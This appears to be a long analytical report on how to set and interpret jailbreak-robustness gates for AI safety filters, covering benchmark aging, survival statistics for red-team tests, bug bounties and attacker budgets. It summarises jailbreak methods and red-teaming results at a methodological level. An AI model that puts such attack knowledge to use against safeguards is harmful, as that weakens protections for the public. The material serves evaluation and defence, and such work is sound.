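The best evidence that robustness results go out of date comes from new attacks. In the US government's test of an AI agent, for example, a new attack did far better than the strongest existing one. But the test compared the two attacks at a single point in time, so it shows that the existing set of attacks was incomplete but not how quickly it became so.

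The main evidence on training comes from Beyer and colleagues, who found that a model looks more robust when its training data resembles the test. *Intent Laundering* (2026) suggests why published items may be easy to learn. HarmBench and an older set called AdvBench overuse alarming phrases, such as "commit identity theft", that even unskilled criminals rarely type. A filter could learn to react to these phrases and miss the same request in ordinary words. New items in the same style would also overuse such phrases, so a hidden test set wouldn't necessarily reveal the filter's weakness.

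Leaks are the hardest to demonstrate because developers rarely release their training data, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on attacks and defences for language models is making little real progress. Leaked answers raise the score on a test of knowledge, but they could raise or lower a robustness score. JailbreakBench's archive stores models' answers beside the attack prompts, so a model trained on a copy might learn either to recognise the attacks or to comply with them. Without access to the training data, estimates of the size of this effect are mostly guesswork.

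Scores are already bunching near the maximum in OpenAI's prompt-injection test, where two successive models scored a perfect 1.000. Bunching makes it hard to rank filters even before scores reach the maximum. Suppose one filter truly lets through 0.1% of attacks and another 0.3%. On a test of 400 attacks, the better filter scores higher only about 57% of the time. The two tie about 31% of the time, and the worse filter scores higher the other 12%.

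### A standard test that lasted

Image classifiers are a counterexample. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run in sequence without tuning. They tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Measured robustness was lower than the papers had claimed in all but two cases, and the shortfall was more than 10% for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

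*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand attack. In its best-known version, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, may change each colour value in a small picture by at most 8/255 (about 3% of the range), and succeeds if the classifier mislabels the picture. The score is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A well-known defence from 2018 scores 44.04%, and the top entry, from 2024, scores 73.71%. Researchers have therefore been able to follow six years of progress on one scale.

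The four causes have done little damage here. AutoAttack computes new changes for each image and model, so there are no stored attack images to leak or train on. Scores haven't bunched at the top, since the leading model classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, 20 points more than under attack. Newer attacks have sometimes lowered scores by almost nothing. On another RobustBench leaderboard, an attack published in 2024 lowered the top entry's score from 42.67% to 42.66%.

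Developers could still tune a defence to AutoAttack's four methods, and testing some defences requires an attack designed for them. RobustBench partly addresses this by excluding classifiers that give attacks no gradient to follow, behave randomly, or run an optimisation each time they label a picture. Many such designs merely disrupt the standard attacks, like those that Athalye and colleagues broke. Croce and colleagues know of no reliable standard test for these designs and would lift the restrictions if one appeared.

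For accepted entries, AutoAttack warns when its one attack that uses only the model's outputs lowers accuracy more than 0.2% further than the gradient-based attacks did. An attacker with less information shouldn't do better, so this suggests the gradients are misleading. One model that triggered the warning had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, and a simple adaptive attack to 7.40%.

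Anyone can also submit a stronger attack. RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. One entry has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but ranks second because an adaptive attack reduced it to 73.10%. Another would rank fifth under AutoAttack, at 71.28%, but ranks sixteenth because attacks transferred from the model it was built on reduced its accuracy to 64.20%.

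Only four of the 99 entries on that leaderboard have a lowest known accuracy more than one point below their AutoAttack score. This is encouraging, though many of the others may never have been tested against an attack designed for them.

The results have lasted, but they concern a rather artificial problem. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are large enough for even simple detectors to catch nearly all the images AutoAttack produces, so the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. Croce and colleagues concede that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. RobustBench would be a reasonable gate for research on its particular problem, but a poor way to decide whether a product is ready for release.

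### Why open-ended text is different

Rando and colleagues explain why jailbreaks have no equivalent of RobustBench. RobustBench limits how much an attacker can change an image, whereas a jailbreak can be any text of any length. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition. People are still better than automated methods at attacking language models, so no program can yet serve as the standard attack, as AutoAttack does for image classifiers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a repeated test may target a different system.

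RobustBench's exclusions would be hard to copy too. Rando and colleagues note that a defence whose output filter resembles the test's judge can score almost perfectly without stopping the harmful answers that the judge misses. The hypothetical chemical-weapons filter could have this problem, but a funder can't exclude output filters from a programme that exists to develop them.

Rando and colleagues favour narrower problems with formal definitions. For example, researchers could study jailbreaks that only add a fixed-length piece of text before the request. An attack suite for that problem might last as long as AutoAttack has. Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that researchers moved away from toy problems to work on real ones. Real attackers, such as a criminal who wants help with chemical weapons, won't keep to a length limit.

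### Renewing the suite

If a suite of jailbreaks is going to age, a funder can at least make replacing it cheap. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automate the work. Their single-message version has these steps:

1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Run four existing attack methods on four small open models, to turn each request into many jailbreak prompts.
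3. Try the prompts on all four models and count how many models each one breaks.
4. Keep the 500 prompts that break the most models.
5. Give the same 500 prompts to every model under test.

The tester produces a new edition by adding recent attacks or models and rerunning the process. In the trials, adding either made the suite more effective.

The suite's average attack success rate was 81.8% on models that were not used to build it. The rate for an unselected sample of 500 prompts from the same pool was 53.1%, so step 4 accounted for much of the gain. WildJailbreaks, an earlier collection, scored 63.2%, and HarmBench scored 18.4%. The HarmBench comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the HarmBench set contained the harmful requests without any jailbreak added.

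A high attack success rate doesn't necessarily make a suite a better gate. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a suite clearly separates two models, meaning that the 95% intervals for their scores don't overlap. The new suite separated 71.1% of pairs, slightly fewer than the 75.6% for HarmBench's plain requests. When most prompts break most models, scores bunch at the bottom instead of the top. Selecting the best prompts for each request raised the share of separated pairs to 84.4% but lowered the average success rate to 73.3%.

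One of the models, a version of Llama 3 protected by the Circuit Breakers defence, let through only 7.0% of the new prompts. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded every time, though possibly on a different version. So a renewed suite can be up to date with published attacks and still have the basic weakness of a fixed suite. Zhang and colleagues say that their method doesn't replace red-teaming.

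Keeping test items private guards against leaks and against models being trained on the items, but a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt a tester sends. A private item may therefore be good for only one test, unless the tester runs the model elsewhere or the contract forbids the company to keep the prompts.

Scheduled revision means setting the date of the next edition in advance, so that neither side can delay it until the results suit them. This takes money and staff, and the date can still slip, as it did for MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark.

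### Scores from different editions

Results from before and after any revision of a benchmark are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues built a second edition that shared no prompts with the first and compared how the two ranked ten models. The rank correlation was 0.82, which means that four of the 45 pairs of models switched order. That is fairly good for a ranking, but a threshold depends on the scores themselves, which can change a lot. Different rules for selecting prompts from the same pool gave average success rates from 53.1% to 81.8%.

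A gate set at "under 1%" on one edition can therefore be much stricter or much looser on the next. The usual remedy is to run some unchanged reference filters on both. Suppose an old filter lets through 2% of the first edition and 6% of the second. A new filter that lets through 3% of the second edition is probably an improvement, even though 3% is worse than the old filter's 2% on the first. The funder should use several reference filters, because a new edition may be much harder for one design and no harder for another. It also has to keep those filters working, which is difficult if they depend on a model that a company can change or withdraw.

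### When the model changes

Results can go out of date even if no attacker learns anything new. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used the same automated search to attack four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The search varied its attacks, kept the most successful of each type, and ran three times on each model. The table gives average attack success rates.

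| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Plain requests, no search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The study's first version, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, reported attack success rates for misinformation of 29% on Gemma 2, 99% on Gemma 3 and 77% on Gemma 4. It counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. The revised figures count only answers that the judge also labelled harmful. They are lower, but the three models rank in the same order.

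Gemma 3 was much less safe than Gemma 2 on misinformation, so test results for Gemma 2 would have been a poor guide to its successor. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training, but can't rule out other changes in training, and the models also differ in size. Three runs per model are too few for statistical significance, although every Gemma 3 run had a higher overall success rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The judge is another weakness, since a larger model agreed with it on only 34 of 46 answers that it had called harmful.

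A static benchmark did detect part of the rise and fall that Mitra says such benchmarks would miss entirely. In the last row of the table, plain HarmBench requests, with no search, succeeded about twice as often on Gemma 3 as on Gemma 2, a difference unlikely to be due to chance with 400 prompts. A team would have noticed a problem if it had rerun its old suite on Gemma 3 instead of carrying over the Gemma 2 result.

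Stored jailbreaks were less useful as a warning. When Mitra replayed attacks saved from one model generation on another, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers, and Gemma 3 looked no weaker than Gemma 1. Yet Zhang and colleagues' stored prompts succeeded 97.4% of the time on the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, compared with 33.7% for Mitra's fresh search. The two studies used different judges, which may explain some of the gap, but their attacks probably also differed greatly in strength. Stored attacks can still work on a later model if the tester selects ones that succeed on several models, and a weak adaptive search can miss many attacks that would succeed.

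### Survival results age too

A red-team survival gate has no published test items to leak, but its result still depends on what attackers knew at the time. Anthropic says in *next generation constitutional classifiers* that as models became more robust, jailbreaks evolved to exploit previously unidentified weaknesses. In 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack developed at AISI had defeated the strongest safeguards deployed in industry, a type of classifier system that had withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming.

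Failures stay valid longer than passes, because a confirmed break holds until somebody changes the system, while a new attack developed in another laboratory can invalidate a pass even if the system stays the same. A funder could reasonably put an expiry date on passes only.

### Setting an expiry date

In principle, a result's expiry date could be based on how often important new attacks appear. If they arrive at random, at an average of λ a month, the chance that none has arrived after t months is e^(−λt). To keep that chance above 80%, a funder can let a result stand for at most 0.22/λ months. With two such attacks in the past two years, λ is 1/12 and the result expires after 2.7 months.

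Two events are far too few to estimate a rate, though. They are compatible with expiry dates from about three weeks to 22 months. The date is therefore best treated as a backstop, with most retests triggered by particular events:

- the underlying model changes, especially if it gains a new kind of input such as images
- the developer changes the filter or the instructions it works from
- someone publishes an attack that breaks a defence of similar design
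- users get new kinds of access, such as tools or much longer conversations

These triggers only work if the developer has to report its changes, since outsiders often can't see them. The size of the retest can also depend on the event. Rerunning the fixed suite takes little enough effort to do after every change, and would probably have caught the decline in Gemma 3. It makes more sense to bring back the human attackers when there is a new model or a new kind of attack.

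How long a pass should last also depends on its purpose. A research gate informs one decision, so the funder can run the test a few weeks beforehand and mostly ignore expiry. A release gate has to cover a system that people may use for a year or more. A pass should expire sooner if the threat model is open-ended, as it is for the chemical-weapons filter, or if a false pass could do serious harm.

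The funder or regulator also has to decide what happens when a pass expires before the retest is finished. If the system stays in use, the developer has little reason to hurry. Suspending it on the expiry date would be harsh if the retest is late only because skilled attackers are in short supply. A short grace period with restricted access seems a sensible compromise, if the original terms of the gate include it.

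## What follows when no attacker succeeds?

An expiry date limits how long a funder relies on a pass, but even a new pass may be weak evidence of robustness. Suppose experts attack the hypothetical chemical-weapons filter for 500 hours and find no universal jailbreak. The filter may be extremely hard to break, or the experts might have found a jailbreak with one more day of work. Engineers face the same problem when a machine runs for months without failing, and their simplest method for dealing with it also works for filters.

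### A constant chance of a break

Assume that every hour of attack is equally likely to produce a break, no matter who is attacking or what they have already tried. If breaks come at an average rate of λ per hour, the mean time to break is 1/λ, and the chance that a defence survives T hours is

e^(−λT)

This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. A defence with a higher rate would have survived the test less than 5% of the time, so 3/T is the 95% upper bound on the rate, and the mean time to break is at least about T/3. (FAR.AI's lower limits on price use the same rule of three, with random draws in place of hours.)

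If attackers spend 3,000 hours without success, the lower bound on the mean time to a successful attack is about 1,000 hours. Anthropic's full interval for that test, 3,242 to 7,417 hours, gives lower bounds from about 1,100 to 2,500 hours.

The calculation also works after a break. With one break in T hours, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.74/T, because at that rate a test would produce one break or none only 5% of the time. The table applies this to Anthropic's two tests from early 2025 and earlier, and shows how much the bound depends on which breaks and hours are counted.

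| Test | Hours | Breaks | Mean time to break is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3,000 | 0 | 1,000 hours |
| Public demonstration, universal jailbreak only | 3,700 | 1 | 780 hours |
| The same, with the borderline case | 3,700 | 2 | 590 hours |
| The same, with everyone who passed all eight levels | 3,700 | 4 | 400 hours |
| Universal jailbreak only, with the hours of all users | 10,000 | 1 | 2,100 hours |

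If nobody had broken the demonstration system, its bound would have been about 1,230 hours. The universal jailbreak lowered that by a little over a third, which is a modest change in the evidence, but it turns a pass into a fail. The two tests also don't show that the demonstration system was weaker than the earlier one. If both systems broke at the same rate and there was only one break, it would have fallen in the demonstration about 55% of the time, because the demonstration had more hours.

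### How often a weak defence survives

The same formula gives the chance of a false pass. A defence with a mean time to break of 40 hours survives a 40-hour test 37% of the time. To cut that to 5%, the test has to last about 120 hours, three times the mean that the gate is intended to exclude.

| True mean time to break | Survives 40 hours | Survives 120 hours | Survives 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
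| 40 hours | 37% | 5% | almost never |
| 167 hours | 79% | 49% | 5% |
| 1,000 hours | 96% | 89% | 61% |
| 5,000 hours | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The hypothetical 500-hour gate therefore reliably excludes filters with a mean below 167 hours, but it also fails 39% of filters with a mean of 1,000 hours, which are six times as hard to break. A filter needs a mean of about 9,750 hours to pass 95% of the time. Between 167 and 9,750 hours, luck plays a large part in the result.

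A longer test that allows one break is better at separating good filters from bad ones. If the experts work for about 790 hours, a filter that suffers one break per 167 hours on average still passes only 5% of the time, and one that averages a break per 2,200 hours or so passes 95% of the time. The attackers have to continue after the first break without reusing it. Allowing a break would be hard to accept in a release gate for chemical weapons, but it could be acceptable in a research gate.

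The funder's starting expectations matter too. Suppose every candidate filter takes attackers an average of either 100 hours (weak) or 1,000 hours (strong) to break. If half the candidates are strong, 99% of those that survive 500 hours are strong. If only one candidate in 100 is strong, 48% of the survivors are. The UK AI Security Institute broke every system it had tested up to late 2025, so a funder has some reason to be pessimistic.

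### Where the model goes wrong

Some evidence supports a constant rate. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from experiments in which people broke into computer systems. They suggest that an attack has three phases, in which attackers first learn about the system, then use standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. The times between breaches in the middle phase fitted a constant rate. They expect success to be less likely in the other two phases, and in *Security intrusion process* they attribute any breach in the learning phase to luck.

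A test that ends while most attackers are still learning will therefore make a defence look too strong. Anthropic's 183 active participants averaged somewhere between 18 and 41 hours each. The one high-risk break of Anthropic's later production filter took 30 hours to find, so many of the 183 may have stopped before they reached the stage where such breaks happen. Six people working 500 hours each would produce the same 3,000-hour total, and the formula would give the same bound, but each person would have far more time to learn.

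The demonstration gives a clearer sign that the rate can rise. All four participants who passed every level did so in the last two of its seven days. If passes were equally likely on every day, that would happen about 0.7% of the time. Practice probably helped, but participants also needed time to get through eight levels, and Anthropic added the cash prizes on the third day. If Anthropic had closed the test after five days, it would have had roughly 2,600 hours without anyone passing every level and a bound of about 880 hours, which is better than the 780 from the full week.

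If the rate of breaks rises over time, a constant-rate estimate based on survival overstates how long the defence will last. Suppose the rate grows in proportion to the hours already spent. After 3,000 hours without a break, it could be as high as one break per 500 hours, twice the maximum under the constant-rate model, and still growing.

The success rate of automated attacks can instead fall over time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that 247 of one method's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step. If the rate falls like this, the constant-rate model overestimates the chance that the same attacker will succeed by continuing. The later hours also add little evidence about attackers who use different methods.

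Attackers also repeat each other's ideas. If two hours in three go on something that another participant has already tried, 3,000 hours count as about 1,000, and the bound on the mean falls to 333 hours. This probably discounts too much, since a model's answers vary and an idea that failed once may work on the tenth try. Anthropic's participants reported using a wide range of techniques, which also suggests less overlap. But 183 people who have read the same forums do not choose their attacks independently, and the repetition makes a defence look stronger than it is.

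Differences in skill may be the largest source of error. The 1,000-hour bound applies to an average hour of that group's work. Suppose the best attackers contributed only 30 of the 3,000 hours. The test would then exclude only mean times below 10 hours for them, so the 1,000-hour bound would overstate the evidence that the defence resists experts. For novices, the bound is probably too low. Most of the people Anthropic invited said they had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters, but the company acknowledges that they represented only a subset of possible adversaries. If the best attacker never entered, the test gives no bound for that person.

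A tester can avoid assuming a constant rate by making no claim beyond the end of the test. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, does this with survival analysis. It measures time in attack strategies tried, and plots the share of harmful goals for which no strategy has yet worked. Goals that no strategy achieves within the budget stay in the data as unbroken so far. The study then averages the curve up to the budget limit, which distinguishes models that have similar final success rates but took different amounts of effort to break. A funder can use such a curve to see whether breaks were still arriving when the test stopped, but predicting the next 500 hours from it would again require an assumption about the rate.

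### Reading strength from a price

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposes measuring security with a market rather than by time. He defines the cost to break as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". Testers can't observe this cost directly, but a reward gives people a reason to come forward if they know a cheap way to break in.

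A reward can put both an upper and a lower bound on the cost to break a system. If a company pays $20,000 for a working break, the cost to break is at most $20,000, because a criminal could have bought the same break for that price. This assumes the finder would sell to a criminal, which many wouldn't. For a lower bound, the company offers a reward for every new vulnerability, repairs each one, and keeps going until the reports stop. Schechter argues that the cost to break is then at least the size of the reward, because anyone who could find another vulnerability for less would profit by reporting it. He suggests starting with a low reward and raising it over time, so that the company doesn't overpay for the easy finds.

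The upper bound needs only one honest sale. The lower bound depends on the behaviour of everyone who stayed away, and so requires much more:

- Capable people know about the reward and can enter.
- They trust the organiser to judge their reports fairly and pay.
- The developer repairs each reported weakness, and the reward stays open long enough for the reports to stop.
- Keeping a break, or selling it elsewhere, is worth less than the reward.
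- The entrants don't agree among themselves to wait for a higher price.

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) examines these conditions by treating the market as an auction. He supports the idea but argues that Schechter was too quick to dismiss resale and collusion. A tester could report a vulnerability, collect the reward, and then sell it to a criminal before the company repairs it. Entrants also have to spend their own time learning the system, whether or not they find anything. Ozment notes that even an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, since entrants also allow for risk and the trouble of taking part.

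The constant-rate model shows how large that gap can be. An expert who earns w dollars an hour elsewhere, and would find a break at rate λ per hour, gains by working on a reward of R dollars only if λR is greater than w, which means the mean time to break must be less than R/w. At an assumed $200 an hour, a $25,000 prize is worth pursuing only if the expert expects to win within 125 hours on average. If the expert also thinks there is an even chance that somebody has already won, the limit falls to about 62 hours.

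An unclaimed $25,000 prize is therefore weak evidence about a filter that might take an expert 1,000 hours to break. The prize would have to be over $200,000 to attract that expert. RSA, a security company, offered up to that amount for breaking the keys used in its encryption, but OpenAI's top bounty is $50,000. Prizes do attract people who value their time less. A hobbyist who values an hour at $20 might work up to 750 hours for Anthropic's original $15,000 prize. For most AI bounties, the number of hours people spent is more informative than the size of the unclaimed prize.

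### Why a prize can go unclaimed

The entry rules of current bounties also exclude people who could have won. Anthropic invited about half of its applicants, and OpenAI vets entrants. Both have good reasons, given the subject of the questions, but each person they turn away makes an unclaimed prize weaker evidence of robustness.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that non-disclosure agreements lead other researchers to exclude themselves from bounty programs. Anthropic's bounty forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's terms are similarly broad. Some researchers publish on social media instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one online commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but felt that signing was "a lot to ask". A few such comments can't show how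 many good attackers stayed away. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how outsiders report jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is reasonable until the developer has repaired a weakness. They want agreements to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay, and to let them tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic already runs a similar programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. The programme doesn't pay for reports, so a lack of them wouldn't support any estimate of a jailbreak's price.

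Developers themselves also judge the reports, often by criteria that entrants can't see. A developer that wants to announce that its model survived has an incentive to reject reports, and entrants who expect this may not submit any. Schechter and Ozment both rely on a trusted third party. In Ozment's version, its job includes holding the prize money in advance, checking the reports, ranking their severity and paying the rewards.

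Finally, somebody may find a break and not report it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their top rewards, so anyone who held back a break that still worked would have gained. Ozment expects competition to limit this, because a rival may report the same weakness first. But if a system has so many weaknesses that two people rarely find the same one, waiting is fairly safe. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods, however many the developer fixes, and if reports never stop, they can't support Schechter's lower bound. The AI Security Institute's run of jailbreaks against GPT-5.6 may be a similar case.

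All of these problems make an unbroken system look stronger than it is.

### Is it security theatre?

Security theatre is protection that reassures people without making them much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that red-teaming comes close to security theatre when companies or governments present it as an answer to every risk. They examined six exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it or what to report afterwards.

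Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and that some kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. Testers found problems in every exercise, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suspect that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of their conflicting interests, while outsiders might recommend it but usually lack the power to enforce it.

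Red-teamers share some of these doubts. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and treats red-teaming as a small part of the tools AI security needs. That objection matters less for the hypothetical gate, because a funder paying for a chemical-weapons filter wants a narrow technical answer about the filter.

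Whether the charge of theatre is fair depends on what the organisers disclose. If they announce only that "red-teamers found no universal jailbreak", readers don't know T and can't calculate a bound. A single 40-minute session without a success would exclude only mean times to success below about 13 minutes. Anthropic published the estimated hours, the attackers' access and the standard for success, which made its claim specific enough for outsiders to criticise, including with the calculations above. Feffer and colleagues don't oppose red-teaming. In all six exercises, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want reports to cover at least the resources used, success against goals set beforehand, the repairs that followed and any other tests of the system.

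The release decisions are harder to defend. A red-team exercise that finds problems but never delays a release may still help developers make repairs. However, a model's survival shouldn't reassure anyone, because the developer would presumably have released it even if it had failed.

### What organisers would have to publish

Total hours and a count of breaks are enough for the constant-rate bound, but not for checking its assumptions. For that, organisers would have to publish:

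- the hours each attacker spent, with names removed, and some measure of experience
- the time of every full and partial break, and of any change to the system, the rules or the prizes
- broad categories of technique, so that readers can estimate how much work was repeated
- how many people the organisers rejected, how many declined to sign, and how many dropped out
- the terms of the agreement, whether anyone won, and why the judges rejected the strongest reports

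Little of this would help an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long repairs take. These figures would be useful, but they leave out how much effort the jailbreaks took. A model with two reported jailbreaks may be harder to jailbreak than a model with one, if people spent 50 times as long attacking the first model.

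Organisers could measure the attackers' skill by including a reference filter whose strength they already know. Suppose comparable attackers have broken the reference many times, in 50 hours on average. If a new group breaks it at about the usual speed and then spends 500 hours on the new filter without success, the mean time to break the new filter is probably at least 167 hours, more than three times the reference's. If the group can't break the reference either, its failure against the new filter is little evidence that the new filter is strong.

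Partial breaks can also help show how much the attackers missed. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 20, and the teams found 16 of them between them, so they missed about four. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if both teams think alike, and nobody can make it if organisers publish only the total number of breaks.

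## How to write an attacker's effort and budget into a gate

A funder who wants those records has to ask for them before the test, in the same document that limits the attackers' effort. A limit of "500 expert hours" leaves most of the details unspecified. It could mean one specialist working for three months with a rack of processors, or 100 people each spending an afternoon typing into a chat window, which a team whose funding is at stake would much prefer.

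The table lists what a gate has to settle. Developers and testers can each exploit a gap, depending on who gains from it.

| What to specify | How to measure it | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | List what attackers can send and see: text only, scores, parameters, the monitor's labels | The developer gives generous access to a version it won't use |
| Knowledge of the defence | List the documents attackers receive, with dates | The developer hands over the documentation in the last week |
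| Skill | Past breaks, or time taken to break a reference filter | A contractor puts famous names in its bid and sends juniors |
| Number of people | Count those who work a minimum number of hours | The organiser counts everyone who logs in once |
| Elapsed time | Start and end dates, less any outages | The developer schedules the test over a holiday |
| Queries | Count every answer the system generates | Attackers pack ten questions into one message |
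| Computation | Operations, or processor-hours on a named chip | The developer picks a wasteful attack, then reports a huge budget |
| Money | Itemised spending, with wages and prizes kept apart | The organiser counts its own overheads as attack spending |
| Tools, including AI | Names and versions of models, with logs | The developer supplies an AI attacker that refuses to attack |
| Bans | State whether moderation is on and how many new accounts attackers get | The developer bans the best attackers and still counts their unused hours |

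Hours worked and elapsed time need separate limits. EN 17640, a European standard for testing the security of IT products in a fixed time, defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task in advance, according to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022). A gate for AI could do the same, and reserve some hours for reading the documentation so that attackers don't spend most of the test learning what they are attacking.

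### Queries and bans

The number of queries allowed can decide which attack looks strongest. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 published jailbreak methods the same budget of up to 100 calls to the target model for each of 200 HarmBench requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second model to write and discard candidate prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variations, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. Best-of-N's final lead is only nine requests in 200 and could be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why TAP's earlier 17-point lead disappeared.

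Prepared attacks did best on very small budgets. One ready-made template succeeded on 62% of requests with a single call, and two of the automated methods needed more than ten calls to match that rate. A gate that allows five tries per request therefore mostly tests resistance to prepared attacks, while one that allows 100 also tests resistance to repeated attempts. A funder that can't decide which matters more can ask for the success rate at every budget up to 100, which takes no more queries than testing at 100 alone.

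A cap on queries to the target doesn't limit the work an attacker does between queries. The most successful method in the comparison averaged 98.7% success across five models and needed only 3.9 calls to the target per request, but it often had a second model rewrite a prompt several times before sending it. He et al. therefore record calls to the attacker's own model separately. They chose calls to the target as the main budget because every attack on a closed model has to make them and testers can count them directly. Refusals, blocked answers, warm-up attempts and each answer in a batch all count towards the budget, and these rules could be copied directly into a contract. The measure excludes the length of messages, their price and the human labour that went into a template, and the study didn't cover conversations of several turns.

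Companies also ration calls by limiting rates and suspending accounts that look abusive. If a developer suspends an account after 20 refusals, an attack that collects 2,000 refusals needs 100 accounts. A release gate can reasonably leave suspensions on and give attackers a fixed supply of new accounts. For a research gate, it makes more sense to turn suspensions off and log the refusals, since the funder can calculate afterwards how many accounts each break would have used. Suspensions also do little to stop a finished jailbreak, which its user may need to send only once.

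### Computation and money

Papers often state an attack's budget in steps, but steps aren't comparable across attacks. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) points out that a step can be a gradient calculation, a rewrite by another model, a whole generation of new prompts or one random sample. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one 20-token suffix.

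Counting arithmetic operations, the measure behind computational pressure, puts these attacks on one scale. Wang and colleagues ran four attacks on small open models and found that success rose quickly and then levelled off. They summarise each attack with the curve

S(B) = a + b(1 − e^(−cB))

where B is the computation spent, a is the score at the start, b is the most that further computation can add, and c sets how fast the gain arrives. (Their score is an AI judge's average rating of severity, from 1 to 10, instead of a share of successes.) When cB reaches 3, the attack has made 95% of its possible gain. A funder could run a small pilot, estimate c, and set the budget for that attack at about 3/c. Any money left over should go to a different method, because the ceiling belongs to the attack and says little about the filter.

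The gate should also name the attack methods, since Wang and colleagues found GCG much less efficient than PAIR. A developer who tested only with GCG could truthfully report a large budget and still learn less than they would have with a smaller budget spent on PAIR.

Ehghaghi and colleagues observe that the rate for converting operations into processor-hours or dollars depends on the hardware or the contract. A gate that sets a limit in dollars therefore needs to specify a price list and a date. Otherwise a tester with discounted computing can run many more operations within the limit than one who pays full price.

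### The Common Criteria's points system

Evaluators of ordinary IT products have combined several kinds of effort into one number for years. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing products such as smart cards and network equipment, laboratories rate each attack by its "attack potential", the total of points for five factors. Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists the 2022 edition as the current methodology, with its latest errata mandatory. ISO (2026) published a new edition of its own version in May.

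The points below and the criticism of a pass number come from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). The chemical-weapons filter and its two jailbreaks are hypothetical.

| Factor | Points available | Guessing a pass number | Jailbreak by an expert in ten days | Jailbreak by a competent amateur with an AI tool in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, rising to 19 beyond six months | 1 | 2 | 0 |
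| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 if proficient, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
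| Total | | 1 | 12 | 4 |

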